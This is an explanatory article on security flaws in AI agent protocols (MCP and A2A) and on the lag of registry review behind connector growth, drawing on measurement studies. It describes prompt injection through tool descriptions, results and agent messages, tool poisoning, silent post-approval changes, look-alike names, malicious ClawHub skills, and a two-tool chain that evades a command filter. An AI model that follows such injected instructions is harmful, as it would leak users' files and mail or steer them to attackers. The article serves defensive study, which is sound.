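# Protocol exploits between AI agents and tools, and why security review lags behind plugin growth

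## How AI agents connect to tools and to each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually by calling tools, which are functions such as "search flights" or "send email". The model only produces text. The program around it scans that text for tool requests, runs the requested tool, and feeds the result back to the model. An agent repeats this loop many times to book a trip.

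Agents get many of their tools from connectors, add-ons that often come from someone other than the agent's developer. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) traces this arrangement to 2023, when structured function calling let models request outside services in a consistent, machine-readable format. Developers still had to write separate adapter code for every service and handle its passwords and errors by hand. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools, so that one connector can serve any agent that supports the standard. In April 2025 Google announced a companion standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it tasks.

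Both protocols specify the format and order of messages. They settle much less about trust: whether a tool's description is honest, whether that description is still the one the user approved, and how much of the user's authority a connector should have. Protocol exploits take advantage of those gaps, and some work without any bug in the code. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) called MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services and warned that it had spread faster than its security model had developed.

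### A travel assistant

The NSA illustrates MCP with travel planning: from a prompt of a few words, an assistant works out the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. A business version of the same assistant has all the connections that matter here. Suppose an employee in Berlin has to be in Mumbai by 14 March and asks the company's assistant to arrange it. The assistant has four outside connections:

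- an expenses-file connector, which runs on the employee's laptop and reads and edits a spreadsheet
- a mailbox connector, which reads and sends the employee's email
- a flight-search connector, which someone at the company found in a public registry (a list from which users or agents find and install connectors) and whose author nobody there has met
- a visa agent, which another firm runs and which the assistant reaches through A2A

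All four connections are ordinary, but each has a different owner, and the model handles text from all of them while working on a single request.

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that runs the model, such as the travel assistant here or, among real products, Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, even if it runs on the user's own laptop. A client is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server. The travel assistant has three MCP connectors, so it creates three clients.

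The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most security duties to the host. The host controls which connections exist, obtains the user's consent, enforces policy and keeps the full conversation. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. When the assistant looks for a flight, the flight server should receive two cities and a date, and nothing from the mailbox.

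Separating the connections gives real protection, but less than it first appears, because the host still gathers what arrives over them into one place for the model to use. According to introductory documentation from the Model Context Protocol project, the protocol does not dictate how applications use language models or manage the context they give them. Once the host combines text from different servers, any further protection depends on how its developer built the application.

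### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange. For the flight search it runs as follows.

1. The client sends the flight server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts (here two airports and a date). An entry can also carry annotations, which are optional hints about the tool's behaviour.
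2. The host combines the lists from all its servers and puts the entries into the model's context, meaning the text that the model works from when it generates its next words. Hosts with a great many tools may load them in stages.
3. The employee makes the request. The model generates a call to the flight-search tool and fills in the arguments. No programmer wrote a rule that links this request to this tool; the model selects it largely on the strength of the description.
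4. The host intercepts the call, asks the employee to confirm it if the developer built in such a step, and has the client send it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs its code. It might query an airline database, and it might do other things as well, because the host sees only what comes back.
6. The server returns a result, which can hold text, images, audio, links to documents or structured data. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the employee or calls another tool.

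A person can intervene at step 4. The specification recommends that there "always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It does not require either, and it leaves the design of the interface to the developer, so an assistant that runs every call without asking still complies with the protocol.

Several details of the exchange matter for security. If a call fails, the server returns an error message, and the specification advises clients to pass it to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, in which case the host may show the user a form and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Tool names have to be unique only within one server, so two connectors can each offer a tool named `search`. The list from step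 1 can also change. A server can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the project's documentation describes delivery as best effort and advises clients to check for changes themselves too.

### Local programs and remote services

The messages above can be sent in two standard ways, which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls transports. With the STDIO (standard input and output) transport, the host starts the server as a program on the user's own machine and exchanges lines of text with it. With Streamable HTTP, the server is a web service, and the client sends each message as an ordinary web request to a single address. Messages mean the same thing on both transports, so the employee may not be able to tell from the conversation which one a connector uses.

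The consequences of a bad connector vary, however. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that a local server runs under the user's identity and inherits access to the user's files and to the settings of the process that started it. The expenses connector may advertise only one tool, which opens one spreadsheet. Unless something else confines it, its code can still open any file the employee can open, because the tool list only describes what the model may request and does not restrict the program itself.

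A remote server has no such access to the laptop. It typically serves many clients at once, and its operator can replace the code at any time without changing anything on the users' machines. Because login is optional in MCP, the server may also be open to anyone who finds it. Padilla points out that they can then use the tool list as a structured inventory of what the server can do. The mailbox connector in the example is remote. The registry offers the flight-search connector in local and remote versions, so whoever installs it chooses between running an unknown author's code on the laptop and sending queries to an unknown operator's machine.

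### Handing a task to another agent

A2A is for work that fits poorly into a single tool call, such as a visa application. An application can take days and involve questions that nobody can list in advance, and the firm that handles it does not want to publish its internal procedures. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. As Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, "you do not get its tools, its memory, its model, or its internal plan".

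The travel assistant first gets an Agent Card, a file at a fixed location on the visa firm's web domain. The card lists the name, addresses and skills of the firm's agent, and the forms of login it accepts. An agent looking for help reads the skills to decide whether to send work there. The visa firm writes its own examples for each skill, and Ghumare remarks that such examples are closer to product copy than to documentation.

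The assistant then sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. For a simple question, such as whether a German citizen needs a visa for India, the visa agent can just reply with a message. For an application, it opens a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and state. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the visa agent needs a scan of the passport, it sets the state to "input required" and waits. It uses a similar state when a login is missing. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. A completed task normally produces an artifact, the protocol's term for a task's output, which in this case is a filled-in application form.

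By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task ends or needs something. For longer jobs, the assistant can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the visa agent a web address to send them to.

A single task often uses both protocols. The A2A project's documentation describes, as an example, a car repair shop where customers talk to the shop's agents over A2A, while each agent uses MCP for its own tools. The visa agent could use a dozen connectors or pass part of the job to another agent, and the travel assistant would see only the task's state, the messages and the artifact.

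Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)'s *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, and the protocol moved in August to AAIF, which the Linux Foundation hosts and which also looks after MCP.

Two other protocols appear in the security literature. The Agent Communication Protocol, IBM's standard for the same purpose as A2A, merged into A2A in August 2025. Ferrag and colleagues describe the Agent Network Protocol as aimed at direct collaboration between agents as peers. The Agentic AI Foundation's August 2026 overview of its projects includes MCP and A2A but not the Agent Network Protocol.

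### Prompt injection

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A well-built database program, for example, receives the query through one channel and the customer's name through another, so a command entered as a name does no damage. A language model has only one channel: the host combines the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls into one stream of text, and the model generates its next words from all of it. The host can label the parts, but the labels are in the same stream. The software doesn't enforce them, so whether the model follows them depends on its training.

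Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data but that the model follows as an instruction. Suppose an assistant is booking travel, and the notes attached to a fare tell it to email the expenses file to some address before it books. A person would find that bizarre, but the model may treat it as one more step in the job, and it has tools to read the file and send email. Both tools would work as designed, and the attacker would need neither a password nor a software bug.

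How often these attacks succeed depends on the model, the defences and the attacker's persistence. Ferrag and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their text to the defences got past them at least half the time. This is poor evidence of the success rate against models of late 2026, but it shows why blocking a fixed set of known attack texts does not prove much about a defence, since a real attacker can rewrite the text and try again.

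Tool descriptions are harder to handle than fares or emails because they are meant to influence the model. "Use this tool for any question about flights, and give airports as three-letter codes" is a legitimate instruction. An instruction to read some other file first may be an attack, but it has the same form and appears in the same place. A filter that removed every instruction would make the tool unusable. Padilla traces several classes of vulnerability to the way the model takes in descriptions as trusted context and then generates the arguments with which real code runs.

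Tool descriptions also enter the context as soon as the host loads the tool list, so a connector can affect the model's behaviour before anyone has used it. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that this lets a malicious server completely bypass the rule that users must consent before a tool runs, and that the server needs no link to other servers because it can have the model carry messages between them. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because if the injected text leads the model to email the expenses file, sending that email is itself a tool call, and an employee who sees an unexpected attachment in the confirmation box can still refuse it. Consent fails when the call looks normal, as when the employee asked for an email to the hotel and the model has added a line to it.

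The travel assistant takes in outside text at more points than its user is likely to notice.

| Text | Who can write it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | Each connector's author | When the host loads the tool list, before any call |
| Flight results and error messages | The connector's operator, and the airlines and resellers whose data it passes on | After each call |
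| Emails | Anyone who has the employee's address | When the assistant reads the mailbox |
| The expenses file | The employee, and any supplier whose invoice text the employee pasted in | When the assistant opens the file |
| The visa firm's Agent Card | The visa firm | When the assistant looks for an agent to do the work |
| Messages and artifacts from the visa agent | The visa agent, and any tool or agent it relied on | During the task and at its end |

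The MCP specification partly addresses this problem. It requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. It leaves the host to decide which servers to trust. Clients can easily check a result's format, but nobody has fully solved the problem of recognising a hostile sentence inside a correctly formatted fare note.

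The risk in the last row of the table is the hardest to trace. The NSA warns that when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the second can misread content as a prompt and pass the effect further down the chain. For example, the visa agent could consult a web page containing a hidden instruction and pass that instruction to the travel assistant inside a completed application form. The form would come from a firm the company chose and has good reason to trust.

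## Why security review has fallen behind

Ferrag and colleagues write that the spread of plugins, connectors and agent protocols "has outpaced discovery mechanisms and security practices", leaving brittle integrations open to many kinds of attack. To show the danger, they list attack success rates from eight studies, all but one 90% or higher. The studies cover prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety rules), backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and poisoned document collections, but none measures an attack on MCP or A2A. The rates give reason to worry about what a hostile connector could do to a model, but they don't measure how many connectors go unchecked.

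Testing whether security review lags behind plugin growth requires measuring both. Growth is fairly easy to count. Review is harder to measure, so researchers have searched connectors for problems that a review should have caught, such as missing logins, unsafe code and hidden instructions. The share of connectors with a given problem ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the problem and the study, and much of that variation comes from how researchers counted.

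### How fast connectors have multiplied

Developers build MCP servers and clients with code libraries called software development kits (SDKs). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that SDK downloads passed 400 million a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase during the year. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the two main packages at about 8.7 million downloads a week in May 2025, or some 38 million a month. If both figures count the same packages, downloads grew about tenfold in 14 months.

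The trend in downloads is informative, but the total is a poor measure of how many people rely on MCP. Automated systems that build and test software often download a new copy of each library on every run, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. A single download can also end up in a product with a million users.

Counts of MCP servers include duplicates. The largest marketplace listed 4,774 servers on 27 March 2025 (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions*). Three months later, Li and Gao (2025, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*) collected 67,057 entries from six registries, some of which pointed to the same code. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*) found that low-value entries inflated the listings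 of six marketplaces, and had 8,060 valid servers to use. By July 2026, Chen, An and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking MCP Security*) had gathered 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique.

The official MCP registry gives a cleaner count. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, eleven months after its first entry, and found 21,643 servers in 72,606 versions. Few have much of a following. Of the 14,353 servers whose code Kraishan could examine, about half had no stars (roughly, public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Claude's own directory lists just over 950 connectors, which millions of people use every day. Most use may therefore go through a small, better-known set, and the rest matters mainly when someone picks a connector from a public registry, as the travel company did for its flight search.

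### Connectors that anyone can use

Three research teams have estimated how many connectors run without a login, and their headline figures range from under 10% to over 90%. Part of the confusion is that a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. OAuth is a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
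|---|---|---|
| Padilla | Live servers without OAuth | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers without OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers with no login of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.6%) |
| Padilla | Live servers with tools that need no credential, in one scan | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| Kraishan | Registry servers whose code or settings leave them open | 1,373 of 14,353 (9.6%) |

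The highest figure, 91.8%, is the least representative. Padilla scanned the internet four times in July 2026, using addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 live servers and ran automated tests against 414 of them. The tests excluded servers that answered the opening message with a login error, as servers with OAuth switched on often do, so the 91.8% mostly describes servers that accept connections without a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included servers that required a login. It found OAuth on 30% of servers, fixed keys or tokens on 29% and nothing on the remaining 41%, which is the best available estimate for servers on the open internet.

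Kraishan's figure is lower because it covers a different population. Many registry entries are packages that run on the user's own machine, and Kraishan used a scanner to search their source code without contacting any live server. The scanner looked for telltale patterns, such as a line that switches authentication off, a setting that accepts requests from any website, or one that makes the program listen on every network address. It flagged 9.57% of servers.

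Some of those flags were wrong. Kraishan checked 42 of them by hand and judged 30 to be real, which gives the scanner a precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) of 30/42, or 0.71. The corrected rate is the observed rate multiplied by the precision:

9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

With only 42 cases checked, the precision is uncertain, and Kraishan gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9% for the corrected rate. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan looked for those in 120 files without any alert and found a real problem in two. That rate is per file, and the average code repository in the census had about 19 files, so many more servers could be affected than the corrected figure suggests, though two cases are too few to estimate how many.

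Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations that exposed nothing sensitive. However, one was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Padilla's repeated scans also suggest that many live servers are experiments. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security check. Some may have been running on laptops that were then closed, or may have been temporary test copies. But only 9 of the 41 servers Padilla rated critical disappeared in those three days, about half the overall rate, so the dangerous ones seem to stay up longer.

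### Unsafe code

The same counting problems affect estimates of how many connectors contain exploitable code. Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers in early 2025, excluded those with fewer than ten GitHub stars, and ran a general-purpose code scanner on the remaining 583. It found at least one vulnerability in 42 of them, or 7.2%, and half of those had passwords or keys written into the code. The often-quoted 7.2% therefore applies only to relatively popular servers, although the paper's summary presents it next to the 1,899 figure.

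Li and Gao flagged 833 servers in four registries. The rates ranged from 1.2% to 4.4% of the entries from which their program could extract tools, about 31,000 in all. A server listed in two registries can count twice. They checked 41 flagged servers from one registry and confirmed 37. They suggest that the registry with the lowest rate may have better vetting, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same registry had the most empty entries and the most servers without instructions.

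Kraishan found a high-severity problem in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correction. The similar figure from a year earlier, 7.2%, is largely about leaked keys in better-known servers, while Kraishan's is mostly about open network settings across a whole registry. None of these censuses repeats an earlier one with the same method, so they cannot show whether connectors are getting safer, getting more dangerous or staying the same.

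The choice of detector can affect results more than the choice of servers. Kraishan's scanner flagged command injection, where text supplied by a caller runs as a command on the machine, in 1.06% of servers. Only 7 of 42 alerts were correct, so the corrected rate is 0.18%. The scanner could detect a line that runs commands, but not whether a caller's text ever reached that line.

Commercial and open-source scanners have the same weakness on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues ran existing scanners on their collection, and these rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts the team checked by hand were real, and different scanners gave different results for the same servers. More than half of the flagged servers could still be vulnerable, because a server may have ten alerts and only one needs to be correct.

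More careful methods do better. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with source code checks and scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, producing 27,123 reports. They tried to reproduce 150 of these in an isolated test environment and succeeded with 124, or 83%. They warn that the total doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are, because one server can generate many reports and most are unconfirmed.

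Nearly a third of those reports concern combinations of tools on a single server. In one example, one tool runs commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, and a second tool writes files. A caller can use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a file, then ask the first to run the file. A reviewer who examined each tool separately might approve both. The team confirmed 19 combinations, and the harmful effect never appeared when they ran only the final step.

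### Deliberately harmful connectors

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's own description or schema. The attacker already controls the connector's text, whereas a careless connector does harm only if an attacker exploits it. Estimates for tool poisoning vary even more widely.

Kraishan's scanner found no cases of poisoning among 14,353 servers. That figure overstates its coverage, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It also looked for known phrasings, so it would have missed an instruction that was worded differently. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations that researchers had published for teaching. Hasan and colleagues reported possible poisoning in 4 of the 73 servers they managed to scan (5.5%). Even if all four alerts were correct, the sample is so small that the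 true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

Padilla reports tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers, but that category also covers servers whose tool list changed without notice between two requests and servers that repeated text the tester had planted. Padilla asks readers to treat such automated counts as estimates. These results suggest that openly poisoned descriptions are rare in public registries, but they are much weaker evidence of how common well-disguised ones are.

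In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and tested them with mcp-scan, the program that produced the 5.5% figure. It caught four, so someone who relied on a clean result would have installed the other 116. The test is a little unfair to mcp-scan, which mainly reads descriptions, because many of the attacks were outside them.

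### Approvals that outlive what was approved

Even a perfect review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had more than one, using the registry's record of each server's description, its packages and the web address where it runs.

Just over half of these servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three. In 40.6%, a description or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same, which Kraishan calls silent drift. And 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different web host under the same name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so an approval given at publication was often out of date within a day.

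The 40.6% sounds worse than it is because any rewritten description counts as silent drift, and 3,242 servers, the great majority of this group, had rewritten theirs. Many of those edits must have been corrections or better wording. The 370 moves to a new host are more worrying, because a user's requests and data may then go to a machine that nobody approved. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine and does not claim that any was malicious. But an ordinary move and a hostile takeover look identical in the registry, and MCP does not notify users who installed the connector earlier.

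The figures understate the problem in another respect, because the registry does not record the tool definitions that the model works from. If the developer of the flight-search connector rewrote a tool's description, the registry entry could stay unchanged. A rug pull, in which a connector turns harmful after approval, could therefore leave no trace in the registry.

Servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity problem. This does not mean that updating a connector makes it unsafe. Kraishan attributes both to loosely run projects. If so, frequent unexplained changes are a warning sign that is easy to spot for someone who cannot read the code. Popularity is a poorer guide, since the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of problems found.

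### What a full review would take

The official registry's 72,606 versions, spread over a year, come to about 199 a day. That figure is slightly low because the records cover only about eleven months. If each version took one hour to review, checking them all would require about 25 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or about 35 working five-day weeks. Updates would make up 70% of the work, and first versions the rest.

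An hour is an assumption, and is probably too long for a small update and too short for a new connector. Hasan and colleagues had to install each server, with its supporting software and login details, before they could scan it for poisoning. They succeeded with 60 out of 83 at the first attempt, and with 73 only after the scanner's developers fixed a fault. Kraishan could not obtain any source code for about a third of the registry, and no amount of reviewing time would help with those entries unless their operators cooperated.

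Still, even 100 reviewers would be a small department for a technology that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all adopted, so the number of connectors does not explain why they go unreviewed.

AI can take over much of the reading. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that examined 19,000 open-source MCP repositories and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in its first run. The work then shifts to confirming the reports and getting the flaws fixed. At the same assumed hour per report, 25 people would need about 136 working days to confirm the 27,123 reports from Zha and colleagues. Better models will probably shorten that too, but they would not settle who has the authority to hold a connector back until its author repairs it.

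### Why nobody has to do it

Publishing a connector takes almost no effort. A developer can generate a working server with one command and put it on a hosting service that supplies a public address and doesn't require a login. In an example from the NSA, the developer of a weather information server sees no need for restrictions, and someone later reuses the server to handle sensitive data about people at the same location. No one re-examines the server when its purpose changes, though neither decision is reckless.

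Login is optional for similar reasons. Padilla traces this to MCP's origins as a way to run programs on the user's own machine, where the operating system already controls who may use them. The designers added web connections without making login the default. Later versions of the specification tightened the rules for servers that use OAuth, but developers can still leave OAuth out.

Registries have little duty to check what they list. Li and Gao found that anyone could publish in them and that they lacked effective security scrutiny. Four of the six registries they studied stored only links to the connectors' code. The host's developer may leave the choice of connectors to the customer. In the travel example, the registry listed the flight-search connector, the assistant accepted it, and the employee who installed it saw a name and a short description. The registry's operator, the assistant's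 developer and the employee could each reasonably suppose that one of the others had checked it.

The specification also keeps changing. The July 2026 release was the fifth in 20 months, and it replaced the protocol's long-running sessions with independent requests and revised how authorization works. Much of this makes MCP safer, but reviewers' checklists go out of date, while servers built for earlier releases stay in the registry. Kraishan found 308 servers that still declared an older way of sending messages, which the specification now discourages. Of these, 44% had a high-severity problem, compared with 12% of servers that used the replacement.

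Finally, changes to a server do not require a new review. The NSA notes that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without asking for consent again. With 50,000 updates a year, requiring approval for every change would soon lead people to click "allow" without reading. A workable rule would have to distinguish a spelling correction from a new destination for the user's data, and the registry does not yet record enough information to do that.

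### Whether connectors will mature as the web did

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA blames MCP's design as much as its rapid spread. It argues that MCP, like early web protocols, was released flexible and underspecified, which gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use it safely. It concludes that security now depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This is an expert judgement based on MCP's documentation and on published research and demonstrations, and the NSA did not measure how many systems are at risk.

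It therefore advises organisations to prefer actively maintained connectors and to put each one through the strictest code audit they have. This is sensible for a single company but wasteful across the economy, because a thousand companies would each spend an hour checking a connector that a registry could have checked once.

The comparison with the early web also gives some reason for hope, because the web became safe enough for banking. npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code, also grew quickly on the work of unvetted individual authors. Kraishan writes that after a series of attacks, package registries introduced versions that nobody can alter after publication, records of where a package came from, and warnings about withdrawn releases. Padilla gives the further examples of Redis and Elasticsearch, databases that originally accepted network connections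 without a password and needed a large clean-up afterwards. On this view, MCP is going through an ordinary early stage, and the censuses were taken when it was at its worst.

Some of the evidence supports this. Hasan and colleagues found that MCP servers received more frequent updates than typical open-source projects, and their code scanner found no vulnerabilities in servers that companies maintain for their own products. Connectors also look healthier than ordinary packages by their figures, but the comparisons prove little. Earlier researchers had found at least one security problem in 46% of Python packages, and 40% of npm packages relied on code with known vulnerabilities, but those researchers used different detectors, and depending on vulnerable code is not the same as containing it. The npm figure does show that known flaws can still be widespread in a registry more than a decade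 old.

The older registries took about ten years to build their safeguards, and attacks prompted much of that work. MCP can adopt similar safeguards sooner. Kraishan proposes that the registry keep a history of tool definitions and that a move to a new web host require the user's consent again. Both would be modest changes to the registry and the applications that rely on it.

Copying npm's safeguards would protect the travel company best if it had chosen the local version of the flight-search connector, because the package on the laptop could be the exact one a reviewer had approved. The operator of the remote version can change it at will, so the code that answers the next request may not be the code the reviewer read. With either version, the reviewer would also have to judge whether a description written in ordinary English might mislead a model, which npm's reviewers never had to do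 for a JavaScript library.

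## Finding a tool or agent and confirming who runs it

Reviewing the flight-search connector does little good if the employee then installs a different connector with a similar name. Before connecting an agent, someone has to find the right add-on and work out who publishes it. For MCP, the usual places to look are the official MCP Registry and marketplaces run by other companies. The owner of an A2A agent can publish its Agent Card at a fixed address on the owner's domain. At best, these routes show who controls a name or domain. They don't show whether that person is honest, since a thief can own a domain just as easily.

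### The official MCP Registry

The official Model Context Protocol registry lists servers but doesn't store their code. According to the project's documentation, each entry gives a server's name, a description and where to get it, which may be an npm package or a remote server's web address. The registry opened in September 2025 and is still a preview.

Before publishing a server, a developer has to prove control of the first part of its name. The Model Context Protocol authentication guide sets out the options. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. The owner of example.com can publish names that begin with `com.example` after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of domain names) or in a file on its website. Nobody else can publish `com.example/flights` without getting control of the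 domain or its key. For GitHub organisations, the registry now allows only owners to publish under the organisation's name, whereas ordinary members previously could too.

The registry makes few other checks. It leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Before the launch, a maintainer told the security company Socket that the team would postpone source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until after the first version. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Under that policy, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. Anyone can report a malicious server or an impostor, and the maintainers can then block it, according to the Model Context Protocol launch announcement of 2025.

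### Marketplaces

The project intends marketplaces, rather than applications, to read the official registry directly. It expects marketplaces to copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, add their own ratings or checks, and pass the result to hosts. Many marketplaces also accept submissions themselves. When a marketplace only links to the code, usually on GitHub, the owner of the linked page can change its contents.

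Marketplaces do not have to add any checks. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, an announcement mainly about running commands through MCP, reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a "malicious trial balloon". The announcement does not name the registries or describe the entry, so it is hard to judge how easily a reviewer could have spotted it. The result is believable, given how little the official registry promises. The test shows that a bad entry can get into most registries, but not that people would install it.

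### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, attackers got people to install malicious add-ons from ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. These add-ons, called skills, are packages of written instructions, often with code, and they have broad access to the user's machine. For Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. He found that 341 of them (12%) were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign.

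Most of the 341 skills used the same trick. The skill's page looked professional and listed a "prerequisite", which was a program to download or a command to paste. That step installed software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers chose subjects that people search for, with 111 skills for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube. Koi also lists 28 variations on ClawHub's name, including `clawhubb`, meant to catch people who mistyped it. A few skills were subtler. Two contained working search code with a hidden backdoor, and one looked like a weather tool but sent the agent's file of secret keys to an outside address.

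By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen to about 8%, but the number of malicious skills found had more than doubled.

These rates do not apply to MCP registries, where Kraishan, and separately Li and Gao, found almost no genuine tool poisoning. But they searched for suspicious wording in tool descriptions, so they could easily have missed a fake prerequisite on an installation page.

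ClawHub responded by adding automatic screening by the malware scanner VirusTotal and the code scanner ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available. Two used nearly the same fake prerequisite as the earlier campaign. A third put its malicious command at the top of a file and added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The other two did their harm through instructions to the agent. One steered financial advice towards links that paid its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a token.

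Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so the five it describes do not give a failure rate. Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's product, so the two reports are not independent. The individual cases are still good evidence, because Unit 42 describes each in detail and OpenClaw deleted all five. The last two are especially hard to screen automatically. A virus scanner can recognise password-stealing software, but a commission link is often legitimate, so someone has to decide whether the user would object to it.

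Deleting a listing does not remove every copy. Trend Micro found that malicious skills ClawHub had taken down were still on other skill sites and in a public code repository. The official MCP Registry has a similar weakness. Its maintainers mark removed servers as deleted but usually leave the entries readable, and each marketplace decides whether to drop its own copies.

### Look-alike names and abandoned accounts

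The official registry's check protects only the exact name. A stranger cannot publish under `com.example` but can register a domain that differs by one letter and pass the same check.

Package names on npm are looser still, because nobody enforces a standard way to mark a package as an MCP server. Developers add something like `-mcp` or `mcp-server-` to the name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these similarities may be innocent, since two developers can each write a connector for the same service. But a user who half-remembers a name can't tell from the listing which package a colleague recommended.

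Old listings can also end up pointing to a stranger's code. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and whoever registers it next can recreate the old project at the same address. Across four marketplaces, Li and Gao found 212 entries that pointed to deleted accounts whose names were available. Another 304 pointed to renamed accounts, for which GitHub forwards visitors to the new name until somebody else registers the old one. These 516 entries are about 1% of the total in the four marketplaces. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had taken over an address this way.

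An attacker can also take over the genuine account. Li and Gao searched 5,659 configuration examples on one marketplace and found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted in by mistake, five of them still valid. Someone with a valid token could alter the real connector under its real name, and a name check would not detect the change. The valid tokens were gone when Li and Gao searched again.

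### Two tools with one name

Tool names can collide even when both servers are genuine, because MCP requires names to be unique only within one server. Li and Gao tested four popular hosts with two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. Three hosts handled the pair correctly. The fourth, the code editor Cursor, included the server's name in each tool name it gave the model, and the model chose the right tool. Cursor then ignored the server's name and ran whichever `send_email` came first in its list.

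The mistake was predictable, which made it more useful to an attacker. Cursor's list followed the order of the servers in its configuration file, so a connector near the top would receive calls meant for tools with the same name further down. In the travel assistant, a flight-search connector with its own `send_email` tool could have collected the employee's outgoing mail, even though the model had made no error. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. The tests used older models, and Cursor may have changed since, but the bug was in the host's code, so a better model would not have prevented it. A host can avoid it by identifying each tool by both its server and its name.

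### Agent Cards at a fixed address

A2A has no official registry. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways to find an agent: fetch its agent card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the owner's domain, search a catalogue, or have someone enter the card or its address by hand. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* noted in 2025 that the protocol defined no standard interface for catalogues. In September 2026, Ghumare still listed the lack of a standard registry as one of A2A's gaps.

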